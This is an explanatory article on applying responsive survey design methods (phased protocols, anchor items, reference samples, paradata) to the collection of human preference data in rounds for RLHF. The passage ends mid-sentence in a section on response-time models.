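# Responsive survey design and the collection of human preference data in rounds

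## Surveys that change course and preference data collected in rounds

In responsive survey design, staff monitor data collection and change the procedure partway through, under rules they set beforehand. Robert Groves and Steven Heeringa, survey methodologists at the University of Michigan, named and defined the method in 2006.

Companies that train AI models on human judgments also collect their data in stages, called rounds. In each round, they pay people, called annotators, to compare a model's responses, then use the comparisons to update the model. Annotators compare the updated model's responses in the next round. The comparisons are supposed to represent the preferences of a target population, such as a product's users or a country's adults. But annotators recruited for speed or good writing may not resemble that population, and the make-up of the pool may shift between rounds. Survey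 researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, so their methods are an obvious place to look for controls.

### Why fixed designs came under strain

*Responsive design for household surveys* (Groves and Heeringa, 2006) describes the established way to run a survey: specify and standardize every feature in advance, carry out the specification, and analyze the results on the basis of that design. This works well when staff can predict costs and errors, but by the early 2000s they often could not. Households had become reluctant to take part, each interview took more calls and visits, and survey organizations risked overspending and still missing their targets. Remedies such as more call-backs, a switch from telephone to personal visits, or a larger payment to respondents may each improve a sample, but nobody knows before fieldwork starts how much they will help or what they will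 cost.

Low response reduces precision because fewer people answer. It can also cause nonresponse bias, the error that arises when willingness to take part is correlated with the answers. If people who work long hours are seldom at home, a survey will underestimate working hours, and interviewing more of the people who are at home will not fix the error.

The strain has grown since Groves and Heeringa wrote. At that time, the monthly US labor force survey, which yields the unemployment rate, still had a response rate of about 95%. According to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026), the rate was 90% in 2013 and 82% by February 2020. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* puts it at 64% in November 2025, shortly after a federal government shutdown. The sample has not grown with the population either, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates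 that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. BLS's *CPS Response Rates* lists privacy concerns and trouble making contact among the main reasons for nonresponse, and research into adaptive design among the remedies.

What made a different approach possible was the computer. Once interviewers carried laptops, survey organizations could log every call, visit and working hour, and staff could study these process records, known as paradata, while the survey was still running. Groves and Heeringa proposed to steer by them, in four steps:

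1. Before collection starts, the researchers identify the design features that may affect the costs and errors of the estimates, such as the size of the payment or the number of call-backs.
2. They choose indicators of those costs and errors and monitor them in the initial phases.
3. In later phases they alter the features, following decision rules that trade cost against error.
4. They combine the data from all phases into a single estimate.

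A phase is a period of data collection during which the sampling, interview mode, recruitment and measurement conditions stay the same. Together, these choices make up the protocol, so a new protocol begins a new phase.

Survey managers had always made changes partway through a survey. Wagner (2010), in *Responsive design and adaptive design*, illustrates what responsive design adds with an example in which staff track each subgroup's response rate and give priority to any subgroup that lags by more than five percentage points. By contrast, some managers see a target slipping and hurriedly raise the payment. In a later post, Wagner calls this a "panic" phase and points out that a survey containing one is hard to replicate. Couper and Wagner (2011), in *Using Paradata and Responsive Design to Manage Survey Nonresponse*, set stricter criteria. They want managers to monitor indicators, have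 a statistical basis for each change, aim it at a particular subset of the sample, record the decision and evaluate it afterwards, which rules out a last-minute raise for everybody.

### The National Survey of Family Growth

The founding example is Cycle 6 of the National Survey of Family Growth (NSFG), a US government survey that asked people aged 15 to 44 about fertility and sexual experience between March 2002 and March 2003. Phase 1 lasted 9 weeks and covered a quarter of the main sample areas, with no limit on call-backs. Staff found that most key estimates settled after 10 to 14 calls, which then became the maximum. During phase 2, which lasted 37 weeks, supervisors directed interviewers using statistical models that predicted from the paradata the chance that the next call would produce an interview. In phase 3, the last 6 weeks, staff pursued only a sample of the remaining nonrespondents.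 They sent their most productive interviewers and doubled the payment for the main interview from $40 to $80, half of it in advance. The response rate was about 64% after phase 2. About 40% of the phase 3 sample took part, and because that sample represented all the remaining nonrespondents, the combined rate was between 78% and 79% (64% plus 40% of the remaining 36%).

A higher response rate does not necessarily mean less bias, and how much Cycle 6 reduced bias is debatable. In *Science and survey management*, Tourangeau (2021) observes that the innovation was using paradata and frequently updated predictions to guide fieldwork, since phases and the sampling of nonrespondents were not new. Tourangeau also finds the statistical goal unclear. Phase 3 favored areas with many open cases and high predicted chances of an interview, and pursuing the easiest people might only add more respondents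 like those who had already answered. Groves and Heeringa offer evidence against this concern, although they call it indirect. Teenagers' response rate had been 6 percentage points higher than the oldest age group's, and phase 3 cut the gap to 3.

The NSFG still collects data in phases. In the current design, each quarterly sample gets four weeks of web collection, then eight weeks in which interviewers also visit, then four weeks of higher payments for a sample of the nonrespondents (Peytchev, Cooney and Lewis, 2025, *2022-2023 National Survey of Family Growth*). Peytchev, Cooney and Lewis (2026), in *2022-2023 National Survey of Family Growth (NSFG)*, report that overall response is now only 26.8%. They compared the respondents with those of a much larger mandatory survey and found that the share with a bachelor's degree was more than 14 percentage points too high after the first phase,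 8.9 after the second and 5.4 after the third. Some other gaps widened. So a change of protocol can still bring in different people when most of the sample does not respond, but it does not make the respondents more representative on every characteristic.

### Responsive and adaptive design

Adaptive survey design is closely related to responsive survey design, and many writers don't distinguish between them. Adaptive design is defined by giving different people different treatment. For instance, the Dutch Labour Force Survey does not interview larger households by web or telephone (Schouten, Calinescu and Luiten, 2013). Researchers may use population registers to decide who gets which treatment before the survey starts, or update those decisions as paradata come in. The idea comes from medical statistics, where treatment depends on the kind of patient and how they have responded so far.

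In a responsive design, researchers learn during collection which treatments work, typically by assigning them at random in an early phase and comparing the results. Schouten and colleagues regard this as a special case of adaptive design, useful when little is known about the sample beforehand. Couper and Wagner use the two terms interchangeably and describe a continuum from one protocol for everyone to a sequence of treatments tailored to each person. Chun, Heeringa and Schouten (2018) use the joint name "responsive and adaptive design" in *Responsive and Adaptive Design for Survey Optimization*. The distinction is still useful for preference data, because a developer has to decide both when to change the protocol and whether to recruit, pay or instruct some annotators differently from others under the same protocol.

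### How preference data train a model

People can usually say which of two responses they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for what makes a response good. Preference data are records of these choices, and training a model on them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes the cycle. An annotator writes a prompt and sees two responses, each from a different variant of the model. The annotator must choose one and rate how much better it is, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Separate guidelines cover helpfulness and safety.

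The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Meta's version is also trained to give a wider gap in score where the annotator marked a strong preference. After training, the reward model can score any number of responses that no person has read.

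Meta then updated the AI model itself, using two methods. In rejection sampling, the AI model produces several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the AI model further on the highest-scoring response. The other method, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the AI model in small steps toward responses that score higher. With either method, the AI model begins to produce responses unlike those the annotators compared, and the reward model's accuracy on them can fall quickly. Meta therefore collected comparisons in rounds, gathering fresh ones of the latest model's responses before each new update. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions.

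Anthropic had worked in a similar way a year earlier. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected their data in three tranches:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, with responses preselected by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
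| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

To check whether the fresh data helped, they also trained one model on comparisons from the first tranche alone and another on an equal number drawn evenly from all three, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, which is good evidence that collecting in rounds helps, at least in the judgment of those crowdworkers.

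At one point, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and they warn that the pool changed and that its quality probably improved during the project. They also note that a high score predicts people's preference for a response only if the crowdworkers represent those people well. A developer who wants the data to represent a target population therefore needs crowdworkers who represent it, and collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people does not make the pool more representative.

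In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect them. Lambert describes a typical purchase from a data vendor as weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. This somewhat resembles a responsive design, with a trial phase followed by a main phase, but the buyer monitors the model's performance rather than the composition of the workforce.

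People also no longer make all the comparisons. In AI feedback, another model compares the responses, and many teams new to the field rely on it to avoid the cost of human data. In some domains, a program can check the responses. It can mark a correct mathematical answer as preferred and a wrong one as rejected, or test whether every sentence of a poem starts with the required letter. Lambert states that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Unlike automatic checks, whose results don't depend on who runs them, AI feedback still raises the question of whose values count, because somebody has to decide what the judging model should favor.

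### How far labeling resembles a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that collecting labels from annotators is similar to conducting a survey. An annotator who reads a prompt on a screen and chooses among fixed answers is doing much the same thing as a web survey respondent. Both kinds of data require accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population. Some experimental evidence supports the parallel. Survey researchers know that people answer more carefully when they consider options one at a time. Eckman and colleagues report that when Kern and others split the labeling of tweets as hate speech and as offensive language across two screens, annotators applied both labels more often, and models trained on those labels performed better. The experiment concerned the layout of the task, so it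 is not evidence that survey methods for recruiting a representative sample would work equally well for annotation.

Surveys differ considerably from annotation. A survey respondent answers many different questions and stops when they run out, whereas an annotator labels similar items repeatedly and often decides when to stop. A single prolific annotator can therefore dominate a dataset, which no NSFG respondent could do. Survey questions are mostly about the respondent, and labeling tasks are mostly about something else, although annotators comparing model responses often give a personal opinion. A survey researcher wants to estimate a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while a developer wants to predict judgments about items that nobody has labeled yet. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the labels on any one item need not mirror the population's views, as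 long as those views are represented across the items as a whole.

The most important difference for collection in rounds is that the objects being judged also change between rounds of preference data, because they come from an updated model. The NSFG used the same questions in its first and last phases, so if the estimates moved, the likely reason was that different people were answering or that the new protocol had affected their answers. When Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from the three tranches, it agreed with the annotators 74%, 70% and 67% of the time. They attributed the decline to better responses, which are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but the pool of crowdworkers was also changing, and the three figures don't show how much each change contributed.

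This makes it hard to see drift, the movement of the collected preferences away from those of the target population over successive rounds. It also complicates the last step of responsive design, pooling the phases into one estimate. Pooling makes sense when every phase asked one population the same thing, but comparisons from different rounds concern different sets of responses. Early answers also shape later questions, because annotators in an early round help determine which responses later annotators compare. In the NSFG, by contrast, respondents reached in the first month had no influence on the wording of questions in the twelfth.

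## Setting the target population and the decision rules before the first round

To detect drift, a developer has to know whose preferences it set out to collect. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, advise survey researchers to define a target population with limits in place and time. Researchers then need a sampling frame (the list or other material used to identify members) that covers the whole population. "Our users" is too vague unless the developer specifies the product, countries and months. Developers can't choose the population from survey methodology alone, and Eckman and colleagues leave open whether it should be the people who use a model or the people it affects.

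### Whose preferences count

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, is an example of collecting preferences without first defining a population. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. They favored candidates who agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on comparing responses. Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Among them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree.

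In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors were only one influence. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases. Customers from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. This candor was unusual. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers document their choices, found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

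The InstructGPT contractors also had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, so a Filipino contractor might be judging on behalf of an American customer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead told its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to rely solely on their own opinions. Before recruiting anyone, a developer should decide whether annotators will judge for others, which requires them to understand the target population, or for themselves, which requires them to resemble it.

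Current users are the most obvious target population for a commercial product. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou argues against weighting such a sample to match the general population. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so census weights would make the sample look more like people who don't use AI. Zou instead estimated the make-up of the user population by multiplying the number of adults in each age and education group by that group's rate of AI use.

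Suppose a country has equal numbers of younger and older adults, and 80% of the younger and 40% of the older use AI. Older people are then a third of users, so a developer that weighted the two age groups equally would give older people one and a half times the influence their share of users warrants.

Zou's argument is convincing if users are the target, but it doesn't show that they should be. The estimated make-up of users also goes out of date as more people start using AI. Zou recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, whose members may differ from other users in ways that age and education don't capture. A developer must also decide whether heavy users should count for more. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user, which limited any one person's influence on what the contractors judged.

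A target population of all adults in named countries includes people who don't use AI, or don't use it yet. National statistics describe this population well, but annotation marketplaces cover it poorly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they could obtain samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered no such samples elsewhere, so they set up 33 separate country studies, with quotas to balance the world's regions. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a later analysis of the data, the dataset covers only one African country and two South American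 ones. PRISM is therefore a reasonable model for sampling British or American adults but a poor one for sampling the world.

PRISM also shows why the choice of target population matters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy. In a simulation, they let random groups of participants pick their favorite model and then checked how everyone else had rated it. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the American sample less well than those picked by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants did at least as well as representative groups for the population as a whole, but their picks left non-white participants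 worse off, which an average over the target population can hide.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to get national coverage without recruiting annotators. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples in 92 countries, and used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. The coverage is much better than PRISM's, but no respondent saw the responses that the dataset records them as preferring, so the data depend on how well a language model can extrapolate from a questionnaire.

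The broadest target population is everyone affected, including, for example, job applicants whose letters an employer summarizes with AI. No list of these people exists, and nobody knows what share each group should have. A developer could instead name the affected groups for each use and consult them separately. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, its members' judgments might deserve more weight. That may well be fair, but groups would then no longer count in proportion to their size.

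Whichever population a developer chooses, no single model will satisfy all of it. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside others. Still, a defined population gives the developer a standard for recruitment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends defining the population and then recruiting a set number of annotators from each group within it. The workable choice for most developers will be users or adults in named countries, with a written list of the groups left out.

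### A definition of drift that can be measured

Drift concerns the gap between the annotators and the target population, so a change in the annotators' answers is not enough to establish it. Take a set of comparisons that stays the same in every round, each with one response that is more cautious than the other. Let a be the percentage of annotators' choices that go to the cautious response, and p the percentage in the target population. Then

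drift since round 1 = (a − p in the current round) − (a − p in round 1)

Suppose a rises from 60% to 68% between rounds 1 and 4. If p stays at 55%, the gap grows from 5 points to 13, so drift is 8 points. If p also rises by 8 points, to 63%, drift is zero, because the annotators and the population changed by the same amount.

In ordinary preference data, a result can change for four reasons, and each needs its own control:

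| Reason for the change | Example | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different people answer | A vendor supplies more annotators from one country | Compare annotators who took part in both rounds, or hold the mix of groups constant |
| Annotators get a different question | New instructions put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness | Keep the protocol fixed, or assign people at random to the old and new versions |
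| Annotators compare different responses | The updated model writes longer answers | Repeat the same comparisons in every round |
| Opinion changes | The public becomes more comfortable with medical advice from AI | Question a separate sample of the population in the same way each time |

Projects that collect preference data often change their mix of workers, their instructions or their quality control along the way. Among Anthropic's select workers, those from the marketplace MTurk usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons and those from Upwork supplied the rest, according to Bai and colleagues. If the two groups differed by 10 points on some question, a move from 80% to 85% would shift the overall result by only half a point, but replacing one group with the other would shift it by the full 10. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project, and told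 contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), Scale AI made ad hoc improvements to its quality control over time. Such improvements may be worthwhile, but they make it hard to tell afterwards why the data changed.

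### Anchor items and the reference sample

Anchor items are comparisons that a developer repeats in every round, with the same prompt and the same two responses. If the results differ between rounds, the cause must be a change in who the raters are, in the protocol or in people's opinions, or else chance.

Some early projects used similar items for quality control. For *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues (2021) completed around 100 tasks themselves, gave the same tasks to every annotator, and monitored how often people agreed, to check the annotators against the researchers. Anchor items for measuring drift have no correct answer, so developers should avoid using them to dismiss people. If everyone who disagrees with the researchers has to leave, the anchor results will look stable even if opinion changes.

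Anchor items can also become recognizable over time. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI mixed benchmark items with real work. Annotators could not tell them apart at first, but the benchmark items became distinguishable as training changed the model's responses. A developer can reduce this problem by adding a few new anchors each round and keeping them alongside the old ones for a while. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, annotators flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later in the sequence, so the developer should also vary where anchors appear in a session.

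A developer can't use anchor items alone to tell a change among annotators from a change in the population. Comparing the same annotators over time helps, but they gain experience and absorb the developer's guidance, so their opinions may change even if the public's don't. The developer can address this with a reference sample, a separate sample of the target population that answers the anchor items under a protocol the developer never changes.

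Pew Research Center's *National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* is a good example of such a protocol, although its benchmarks concern matters like religion and party affiliation. Each year, Pew draws a sample of American adults from the postal service's list of addresses. The *2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* and the *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* describe the same procedure. People receive a letter inviting them to answer online, those who don't respond get a paper questionnaire, and anyone can call a toll-free number instead. The survey had 5,022 respondents in 2025 and 5,511 in 2026. The share who answered on paper rose from 46% to 49%, so even a fixed protocol doesn't produce identical conditions.

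A reference sample has errors of its own, because some people won't respond. But drift is defined only by changes in the gap, so a constant error, such as always understating caution by 3 points, cancels out. Speed is a bigger difficulty, because NPORS takes more than four months to collect, whereas preference data often arrive weekly. The practical arrangement is to give annotators anchor items in every round and question the reference sample perhaps only every few months.

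### How often people repeat their own choices

Some anchor results will change simply because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like AI responses that draw on their personal information, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

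Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of repeated choices could plausibly lie between about 57% and 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because they came from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as not repeating the choice, so not all of the other 32% were reversals.

Larger datasets provide similar evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people sometimes have no real preference, and sometimes form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

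Some apparent disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, not far from the 68% rate at which people gave the same answer twice in the small retest. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Aggregate results can be stable even when individual respondents are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of human preferences about advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the results. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 is perfect, so the random errors largely averaged out. This test would miss a bias that all respondents shared, because the bias would appear in both halves.

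The retest rate gives a rough noise level for anchor items. Suppose 100 annotators judge one item in two rounds and 32 of them switch sides. If opinion hasn't changed, about as many should switch in each direction, but chance could move the result by up to about 11 percentage points (1.96 × √32, out of 100). With 20 anchor items, the same calculation gives about 2.5 points for the average across items, or somewhat more because each person's answers are related. A developer should therefore base its alarm on the average. If it tests the 20 items separately at the usual 95% level, it should expect about one false alarm per round.

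Removing inconsistent annotators to reduce noise can change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer that wants such a filter should decide on it beforehand and treat it as part of the protocol.

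### A one-page plan for a round

A plan that applies responsive design to a round of preference data can fit on a page. The one below is for a developer that wants to represent American adults, and its numbers are illustrative:

| Part of the plan | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Target population | Adults living in the United States, January to June 2027 |
| Annotators' role | Give their own preferences |
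| Features that may change | Payment, recruitment source, number of reminders |
| Features that stay fixed | Instructions, screen layout, rules for excluding annotators |
| Error indicators | Drift on the average of 20 anchor items; each group's shortfall; the R-indicator, a measure of how evenly willingness to take part is spread; each annotator's share of the comparisons |
| Cost indicators | Cost per usable comparison; days needed to fill each group's quota |
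| If drift exceeds 5 points | Keep the new comparisons out of training until staff find the cause |
| If a group falls 5 points short of its share | Recruit from that group first |
| If one annotator reaches 1% of comparisons | Assign that person no more work in this round |
| If costs run 20% over budget for two weeks | Collect fewer comparisons from over-represented groups |
| Who decides | The data manager applies these rules; someone outside the model team approves any other change |

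The drift threshold has to exceed the combined noise in the annotators' and the reference sample's answers, or the developer will keep reacting to chance variation. The limit on each annotator's share of the data guards against the kind of concentration seen in WebGPT, where five contractors supplied about half of the data.

None of the rules depends on whether the new model is winning its comparisons, because managers who can change recruitment whenever they dislike the results may keep adjusting it until the model looks good and then stop. Even honest managers are more likely to look for faults in data that disappoint them. Writing the rules beforehand prevents managers from changing recruitment to suit the results. It also gives analysts a record of exactly why each group received the treatment it did, which they need when they weight the data.

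A plan won't anticipate everything. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. A plan too rigid to allow that sensible change would have been worse than no plan. A developer who changes the plan should record the reason, start a new phase and, where possible, run the old and new versions in parallel for a short time. Rules fixed in advance can also be bad, and a badly chosen threshold will produce the same mistake every round, though the developer can at least find it afterwards.

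### When values rightly change

A serious objection to all of this is that people's values change, sometimes for good reasons, so a developer that holds its data to an old benchmark may be preserving outdated opinions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that engineers developed reinforcement learning with rewards they assumed to be stable, whereas human preferences constantly change with experience.

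The benchmark is a reference sample, which keeps the method of asking fixed but lets the answers change. The objection would be decisive if the benchmark were instead the first round's answers. If the public becomes more willing to accept medical advice from AI, the reference sample should show it, and the developer should update its target. If only the annotators change, the developer has a problem with its data. The definition of drift distinguishes these cases because it subtracts the population's current opinion from the annotators' current answers.

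To maintain the benchmark, a developer should retire an anchor item when events have made one of its responses false, and should give each set of reference results an expiry date. The population may also change, especially if the target is current users. Part of any shift in the reference results will then come from new users joining, and the developer should report that part separately from changes of mind.

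People partly form their preferences in response to the question. Keeping the wording fixed makes the results comparable over time, but it may also preserve the quirks of an arbitrary choice. Giving a random part of the reference sample a second wording would show how much the conclusions depend on the wording.

Even a perfect reference sample could show only that opinion had changed, and the developer would still have to decide whether to follow it. Kirk and colleagues note that some people want human-like AI despite evidence that it can harm them. If a developer intends to refuse certain things whatever the majority prefers, it should write those limits into the plan before the first round, so that nobody later mistakes them for the public's preferences.

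## Recording how annotators work and what those records reveal

Decision rules are useful only if staff can tell, while a round is still running, how well the protocol is working. Anchor items can reveal a change in the answers, and paradata can help explain it by showing who is taking part and how they do the task. Groves and Heeringa described the paradata from Cycle 6 of the NSFG in unusual detail, along with the model they built from those data.

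### What the NSFG recorded

Before interviewers contacted any households, the staff who listed addresses recorded features of each area, such as abandoned buildings, walled subdivisions, signs that residents did not speak English, and possible dangers to interviewers. For each dwelling, they noted locked gates, the number of homes in the building, signs of children, such as toys, and signs that an adult was at home during the day.

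Interviewers logged the time, day and outcome of every call. When someone answered the door, the interviewer recorded whether that person asked a question, said it was a bad time or spoke negatively about the survey. Managers also had records of each interviewer's experience, performance in training and daily hours spent on travel, administration and interviewing.

Most of these records did not require a completed interview, so they covered households that never responded as well as those that did. Groves and Heeringa chose each item because earlier research had linked it to the difficulty of either reaching people or persuading them. The two problems need different remedies. More evening calls may help with a household that is always out, but they won't help much with someone who has already refused.

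### Predicting the result of the next call

From these records, Groves and Heeringa estimated the chance that the next call on a household would produce an interview. Each call was one row of data, containing what the staff knew before making it. The model adds up coefficients to give the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of an interview divided by the chance of no interview. A coefficient of b therefore multiplies the odds by e^b. These are some of the coefficients for the main interview:

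| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The previous call reached someone | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| The selected person is a teenager | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Each earlier contact | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Each earlier call | −0.066 | 0.94 |
| The selected person speaks Spanish | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Someone showed resistance at an earlier contact | −2.28 | 0.10 |

Suppose interviewers have made five calls to a household and reached somebody once, but not on the latest call. The model starts at −3.95, adds 4.58 because there has been some contact, subtracts 0.33 for the five calls and adds 0.12 for the one contact. If every other predictor is zero, the total is 0.42, which corresponds to a 60% chance of an interview. If the person showed resistance at that contact, the total falls to −1.86 and the chance to 13%.

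These coefficients describe associations. The households still outstanding after ten calls are mostly the difficult ones, so the negative coefficient for earlier calls does not mean that each call makes people less willing to take part.

The staff used the predictions to sort areas into groups for phase 3. In the group with the highest predictions, 54% of eligible people responded, compared with 35% in the group with the lowest. The predictions therefore separated easier areas from harder ones, but they saved little effort, because every group yielded between 0.13 and 0.17 interviews per call.

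Interviewers can also make good predictions without a model. In the Chicago Mind and Body Survey, another of Groves and Heeringa's examples, interviewers judged which of the remaining people were likely to cooperate under a new protocol with a higher payment. About 74% of those they considered likely cooperated, compared with 38.5% of the others. The two surveys are too different to compare interviewers with models fairly, but a developer should probably ask the people who manage its annotators what they expect before building an elaborate model.

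### Why early predictions go wrong

Managers most need predictions early, when they can still change course, but this is when predictions are least reliable. *Deriving Priors for Bayesian Prediction of Daily Response Propensity* (West, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Few paradata have accumulated. Many of the first respondents are easy to recruit, and they may differ from later ones in ways that nobody has recorded yet. Interviewers may also choose whom to visit first based on things they notice but don't log. A model fitted in the second week can therefore be wrong about the people who remain, and managers who rely on it may intervene at the wrong time.

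The Bayesian remedy is to begin with an estimate from earlier data, called a prior, and revise it as new data arrive. For one coefficient, suppose the prior estimate is b₀ with variance v₀ (a measure of its uncertainty), and the current data alone give b₁ with variance v₁. The combined estimate is approximately

b = (b₀/v₀ + b₁/v₁) / (1/v₀ + 1/v₁)

Suppose past surveys put the coefficient for resistance at −2.0 with a variance of 0.25, and the first week's data put it at −1.0 with a variance of 1. The combined estimate is −1.8, close to the prior. If the current data still give −1.0 later, but with a variance of 0.0625, the combined estimate moves to −1.2.

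West and colleagues tested this on five quarters of the NSFG between June 2015 and September 2016. For each quarter they took priors from the previous eight, but gave the history only about as much weight as one typical quarter so that it would not swamp the new data. They made a prediction for every day from the 7th to the 84th and compared it with that of a model fitted to the whole quarter. Using priors brought the daily predictions closer to the final ones, most of all in the early-to-middle period, when managers often consider changes. Priors from eight published studies also helped, though less consistently, and these studies covered only 33 of the model's 72 coefficients.

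The result is encouraging but limited. The benchmark was another model's prediction, and that model was only moderately accurate. Given one call that produced a screening interview and one that did not, it would rank the successful call higher 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the quarter, compared with 50% for guessing. The NSFG's procedures and response rates were also very stable during these years. A developer that changes its payment or vendor every few weeks will find its history less useful and should give that history a larger variance.

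New surveys have no past data on which to base predictions. For an article in methods, data, analyses (2020), Coffey, West, Wagner and Elliott asked 20 survey managers, eight from the University of Michigan and twelve from the Census Bureau, to estimate response rates for different kinds of household. They converted the answers into coefficients and averaged them to form priors. These priors modestly improved predictions in the middle and late parts of a quarter, but generally did no better than past data. For a first round of preference data, vendors' records from similar projects are therefore likely to be a better source than managers' opinions, if vendors will share them.

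### The equivalent records for preference data

An annotation platform can record much of what people do without employing anyone to watch. Each record has more than one possible meaning:

| Record | What it may reveal | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitations declined or ignored | Groups that the protocol fails to attract | People were busy that week |
| Items skipped | Topics that people find upsetting or hard to judge | Unclear instructions |
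| Time per item | Effort or difficulty | Long responses, or a break for coffee |
| Reading and re-reading | The parts of a response that people considered | The mouse moved but the person wasn't reading |
| Revisions | A close decision | A misplaced click |
| Session length | Fatigue | Some people like to work in long sessions |
| Dropout | A tedious or badly paid task | The person found other work |

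The NSFG's records mostly covered the effort to get an interview, whereas an annotation platform's records mostly cover what happens after a person agrees to take part. If recording starts when someone opens the first item, the developer has no data on the people who ignored the invitation, so it can't estimate response propensity. Developers that use a vendor should therefore require in the contract that the vendor share its invitation records, including whatever it knows about those who declined.

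### Response time and strength of preference

Time per item is easy to record, and some researchers hope to use it for more than detecting careless work. A bare choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. If people choose faster when their preference is strong, the time they take could indicate its strength without any extra questions.

The drift-diffusion model, a theory of decision-making from psychology, predicts exactly this. Imagine a marker halfway between two finish lines, one for each response. Evidence pushes the marker toward the response the person values more, at a speed r equal to the difference in value, while random noise jolts it back and forth. The person decides when the marker reaches either line, at distance a from the start. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*,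 use, this gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as a positive input grows, and the average time is a² when r is zero. Apart from its scale, the first formula is the one that reward models already use. With a = 1, the two formulas give:

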